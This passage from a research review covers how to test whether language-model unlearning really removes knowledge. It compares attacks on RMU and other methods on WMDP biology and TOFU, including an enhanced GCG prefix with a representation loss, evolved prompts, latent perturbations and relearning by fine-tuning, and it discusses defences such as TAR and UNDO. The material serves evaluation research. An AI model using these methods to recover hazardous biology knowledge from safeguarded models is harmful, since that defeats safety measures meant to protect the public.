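A fixed limit would also exclude some of the strongest attacks. Fine-tuning on a thousand passages uses a lot of information, but someone trying to recover hazardous knowledge from an open-weight model would have no reason to avoid it. Reporting the budget with every result makes more sense than forbidding attacks that exceed a limit. Readers can then treat a success with a large budget as evidence about what an attacker could achieve, and a success with a small one as evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.

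### Which studies used which controls

| Study and attack | Correct answers used in the attack | Scored on other questions | Attacked the original | Attacked a never-exposed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues, soft tokens with neutral targets | None | In some experiments | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, soft tokens with answer targets | All the scored answers | No | Yes | Yes |
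| Łucki and colleagues, direction removal | None directly | Yes | No | No |
| Łucki and colleagues, text prefix | 6 | Nearly all | No | No |
| Che and colleagues, embedding and latent perturbations | 64 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deeb and Roger, fine-tuning | 628 | Yes, on independent facts | Yes | For birthdays only |
| O'Brien and colleagues, latent perturbations | 32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(For TOFU, "the original" means the model fine-tuned on all the authors. For O'Brien and colleagues, it means the unfiltered model.)

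Two of these studies each ran the same attack on an unlearned model, the original model and a control model never exposed to the removed knowledge. Chen and colleagues attacked the embeddings but used the answers they scored as the attack's targets. O'Brien and colleagues scored their attack on held-out questions but perturbed activations at several layers. Neither study tested all three kinds of model with an embedding-space attack that used neutral targets or held-out questions. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models and suggest using them to study unlearning, so a tester could run this experiment without pretraining new models.

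## What does it show when an attack recovers nothing?

A failed attack shows that one search, with one loss function and a limited number of steps, did not recover the knowledge. The knowledge may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak. A successful attack is much stronger evidence about whether the model kept the knowledge, unless the attack itself supplied the answer.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of removal when the attack usually works on models whose knowledge is only suppressed. Let $f$ be the chance that the attack fails on such a model. If the knowledge has been removed, the attack always fails (ignoring lucky guesses), so by Bayes' rule a failure multiplies the odds in favour of removal by $1/f$. For a tester who starts with even odds, a failure raises the probability of removal from 50% to only 59% if the attack works on 30% of suppressed models, but to 95% if it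 works on 95% of them.

To estimate $f$, a tester can attack a model that is known to still have the knowledge, such as one trained only to refuse. Łucki and colleagues did this with five methods, all of which raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions by at least 20 points. But one of them, the logit lens, recovered almost nothing from the RMU model, even though removing a direction from the same weights restored the full score. An attack can therefore pass this check and still miss knowledge that is hidden in a different way.

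### How GCG failed against RMU and then succeeded

Standard GCG, the search over real tokens, places its string after the question and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. Two teams, one of them RMU's designers, reported that GCG did not work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues then moved the string in front of the question and changed the loss, and the RMU model's biology score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%.

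The standard version failed because of where RMU's noise enters. In one WMDP question, the noise started at "vir", the first token of "virulence". From that token on, the activations after layer 7 were very similar to each other, with cosine similarities above 0.8, while those of earlier tokens were still distinct. The noise also grows as the model writes. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then recommended a "hand sananitizer", and soon produced only fragments. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which each new word about microbes adds more noise.

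A string placed after the question cannot keep the noise out of the question's activations, because the model reads from left to right and the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Reaching the usual target would not help either. When Łucki and colleagues supplied the beginning of a correct answer by hand, the model still went on to produce nonsense, so GCG could have reached its target perfectly and recovered nothing. Schwinn and colleagues' soft tokens also follow the question and would probably have the same problem.

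The improved attack, enhanced GCG, tries to keep the noise from starting. Its main loss compares the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model on the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{n\,|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert h^{\text{unlearned}}_{l}(t_i \mid s) - h^{\text{original}}_{l}(t_i \mid s)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the prefix, $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens that follow it, and $L$ contains layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU edited. For RMU, the sum includes the question's tokens, where the noise begins, and gives extra weight to early tokens. Łucki and colleagues kept the search from stalling by first optimising the prefix on an easier prompt, then starting from that result on harder ones.

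Even this attack recovered much less than direction removal did. The score from a sound attack is a lower limit on the surviving knowledge, and we can't tell from the attack alone how far the score is below the true level.

Testers could make failed attacks more informative by reporting the final loss. If the loss is still high, the search has stalled, and more steps or a new starting point may help, as extra steps did for Chen and colleagues' soft tokens. If the loss is low but the answers are still missing, the optimization worked and the tester probably chose the wrong objective.

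### Knowledge that no input can reach

Some knowledge may be in the weights and yet be out of reach of every prompt and soft prompt. Take a toy network in which one unit adds

$$v\,\max(0,\; k\cdot h + b)$$

to the activations. The vector $k$ detects the name of the invented novelist Teodor Alvenmark, and $v$ pushes the output towards "Bergen". The network rescales $h$ to length 64 before this step, and $k$ has length 1, so $k\cdot h$ can never exceed 64. If unlearning sets $b$ to −65, the unit stays silent whatever the input, and even soft tokens of unlimited size cannot activate it. But $v$ still points to Bergen, and anyone who raised $b$ again would get the answer back.

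Fine-tuning could miss this fact as well. A silent unit has a gradient of zero, so training would not change it directly, although random noise in the weights might reactivate it. The example is contrived, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat similar weakness in a real method. Models treated with representation noising resisted several fine-tuning attacks fairly well, but were much more vulnerable when the attacker first shrank and slightly perturbed the weights.

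### Prompts that evolve

Typed prompts can also recover far more than a standard test suggests if the attacker learns from failed attempts. In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), one language model rewrites a question in many ways, the unlearned model answers, and a score measures how much of the hidden answer came out. On TOFU, a judge assigns the score, while on WMDP the score is the probability of the correct letter. The highest-scoring prompts become the starting points for the next round. Five rounds allow up to 4,220 prompts per question, and the search stops at the first success.

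The table gives the percentage of 100 WMDP biology questions that each unlearned version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once.

| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 random samples | Evolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training to say "I don't know" | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| UNDIAL (imitates its own outputs with the target tokens marked down) | 26 | 51 | 85 |
| Preference training to say "I don't know" | 28 | 58 | 69 |
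| NPO | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO (NPO without the reference model) | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 21 | 24 | 31 |

On the plain questions, all six models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, plain questions recovered between 0% and 4.75% of the answers, while evolved prompts recovered between 8.25% and 60%. A low score on a fixed set of questions is poor evidence that a model will withstand an adaptive attacker.

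It is less clear how much of this is recovered knowledge, because the attacking model is given the correct answer. For TOFU, it is told not to put the answer in the prompt, but it can still hint at it. One original question asked how a fictitious author named Nikolai Abilov identifies, and the correct answer was that he is LGBTQ+. The evolved prompt asked for a diary entry in which Nikolai explores "his identity and the challenges faced within his community". A model never trained on text about him might well give the same answer. For WMDP, the instructions can even tell the attacker to add keywords unique to the correct answer. Some rewritten questions also ask something different from the original. Rybak and colleagues argue that if a model has truly forgotten, no attacker who uses only prompts should reliably recover the information. That does not hold when the attacker has the answer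 and can steer the model towards guessing it. They did not test how often this happens by attacking a model that had never been exposed to the information.

The low scores in the last two rows are also hard to interpret. A model that made a new random guess for each sample would almost always find the correct letter within 1,000 samples, but these two models improved by only three or four questions. They must have repeated the same choice nearly every time. In both of the SimNPO examples that Rybak and colleagues print, the model at first gave more than 80% of the probability to B. A model that always chose the same letter would score about 25% and resist most attacks on a multiple-choice test, however much biology it still knew.

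Resistance to one kind of attack also does not predict resistance to another. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar accuracy on WMDP and similar learning curves when Rybak and colleagues fine-tuned them on forgotten data. Yet evolved prompts succeeded on 60% of questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. On TOFU, they succeeded on 36% with NPO and 60% with SimNPO.

### Defences trained against the attack

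A developer can run an attack during unlearning and train the model to withstand it. Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues combined with RMU, does this with perturbations of the hidden activations. Its inner loop runs the usual latent attack, choosing a perturbation of limited length that minimises the model's loss on the forget-set text. The outer loop then changes the weights to minimise RMU's usual loss with that perturbation in place on the hazardous text, so that the activations end up near the random direction despite the attack.

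This training made little difference in Che and colleagues' benchmark, where tampering attacks, including fine-tuning, recovered at least as much biology knowledge from this model as from one treated with RMU alone. The training only covers perturbations up to a certain size at certain layers, and fine-tuning is not one of them. The inner loop also has to be short because it runs repeatedly during training, so a tester with more time can search harder than the attack used in training did. A failed latent attack on such a model is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the developer trained the model to resist that attack and may have succeeded without removing anything.

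Tamper attack resistance (TAR) prepares the model for changes to its weights. Its inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text, minimising the ordinary training loss as an attacker would. Write $a(\theta)$ for the weights after such an attack. The outer loop minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[-H\big(a(\theta)\big)\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

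where $H$ is the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalises losses of general ability, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. High entropy means that the copy spreads its probability over many possible next words. The developer is looking for weights from which an attacker can fine-tune on virology and still end up with a model that is unsure about it.

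TAR's model resisted attack best in the benchmark, but it could barely write, so its low scores are hard to interpret. Its knowledge of biology might be gone, or it might still be there in a network too damaged to use it. In the second case, a short fine-tuning attack would have to repair the model's ability to write before any biology could show. The tester could separate the two possibilities by training the model on general text until it writes normally again, then attacking it.

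Lee and colleagues tried TAR but, in the time they spent, could not find settings that kept a reasonable level of general performance. They also point out that a few of the fine-tuning attacks in TAR's own evaluation recovered everything.

### Relearning as a stronger check

Relearning can restore knowledge that no input would recover, because it changes the weights. It can also teach the model the missing facts, so the choice of training text matters. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on text related to the forgotten material but without the answers to the test questions.

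For TOFU, the researchers made Phi-1.5, a small model, forget ten authors. They chose one book by each author, held back every question and answer that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the model on a sample of the rest. The dataset credits one of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, with *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the model completed the list of his books with "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on text that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, it again produced "Le Petit Sultan", which it is unlikely to have guessed. The researchers ran a similar test with excerpts from the Harry Potter books, leaving out every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model recovered her full name.

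In both tests, fine-tuning recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often the longer unlearning had gone on. Longer unlearning may have erased more, or it may have moved the weights so far that the same fine-tuning no longer brought them back. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning, so a tester who measured only at the end of a long run would have underestimated the recovery.

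Hu and colleagues also tried this on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They fine-tuned models on general paragraphs from public articles, then had GPT-4 grade answers to 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, the average grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale. Some of that rise probably comes from restored fluency, because the grade reflects an answer's general quality and the published example from the unlearned model is badly garbled. The recovered book titles are more convincing because fluency alone is less likely to explain them.

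Relearning can also fail when knowledge is still present. Hu and colleagues studied this with lists of common names that Llama-2-7B had memorised and then unlearned. In these lists, "Mark" followed "Anthony". They fine-tuned the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and tested whether "Mark" came back. When the pair had appeared seven times, it returned in every test after 17 steps of fine-tuning. With three appearances it returned in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Relearning apparently works through associations, so an isolated fact may stay hidden unless the training text is closely linked to it. This may partly explain why Deeb and Roger recovered so few random birthdays after two of their three unlearning methods, though the birthdays may also have been erased.

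Results for RMU depended on what the attacker knew and how the tester scored the answers. Relearning worked much better when Hu and colleagues knew which layer RMU had corrupted. They easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences properly again. A tester who tried only sentence completion would have reported that the attack failed, even though the model could still choose the right answers.

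### Starting again with a new network

Training a model to imitate one that never had some knowledge is not enough to remove that knowledge. Lee and colleagues showed this with small models trained from scratch. One 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean, and another learned only English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the outputs barely differed. By the retraining standard, which compares outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had been trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

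This suggests removing knowledge through distillation. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then trains a new network to imitate its outputs. Because the new network starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs, knowledge that never appears in them has no obvious way to reach it. Any knowledge that still appears can be passed on, so the result depends on how well the first step works. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division, RMU was a poorer starting point than a method that pushes predictions on forget-set text towards uniform guessing.

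Training a new network costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network starts afresh. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. On the small language and arithmetic models, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60–80% of the compute of full retraining, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

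These failures to relearn quickly are more informative than most failed attacks. Any model can learn Korean from enough Korean text, so Lee and colleagues compared each model's speed with that of a model that had never been exposed to Korean. They also tried ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at every stage, so a stalled search is a less likely explanation for the slow relearning.

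The results on hazardous knowledge are much weaker. For Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, Lee and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise, so much of the old structure may survive. The treated models relearned WMDP material more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. However, they scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. When Lee and colleagues increased the damage to $\alpha = 0.6$, which had worked well on the small models, MMLU accuracy after repair was 25%, no better than guessing. They attribute this to too little repair training, since they used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma-2-2B's original training. A developer with the original data and more compute might do better, but these experiments didn't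 test that.

Lee and colleagues tested their models only by relearning, not with soft prompts, latent perturbations or direction removal. Relearning is also the preferred test in newer work, such as *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses it to check whether TOFU knowledge is gone. There is good reason to expect the other attacks to fail too on a network that started from random weights, because it never held the knowledge. That reason doesn't apply to a shrunken copy of the old network, and Rybak and colleagues' results for NPO and SimNPO show that two models can relearn at a similar rate and still differ widely in what prompts extract from them.
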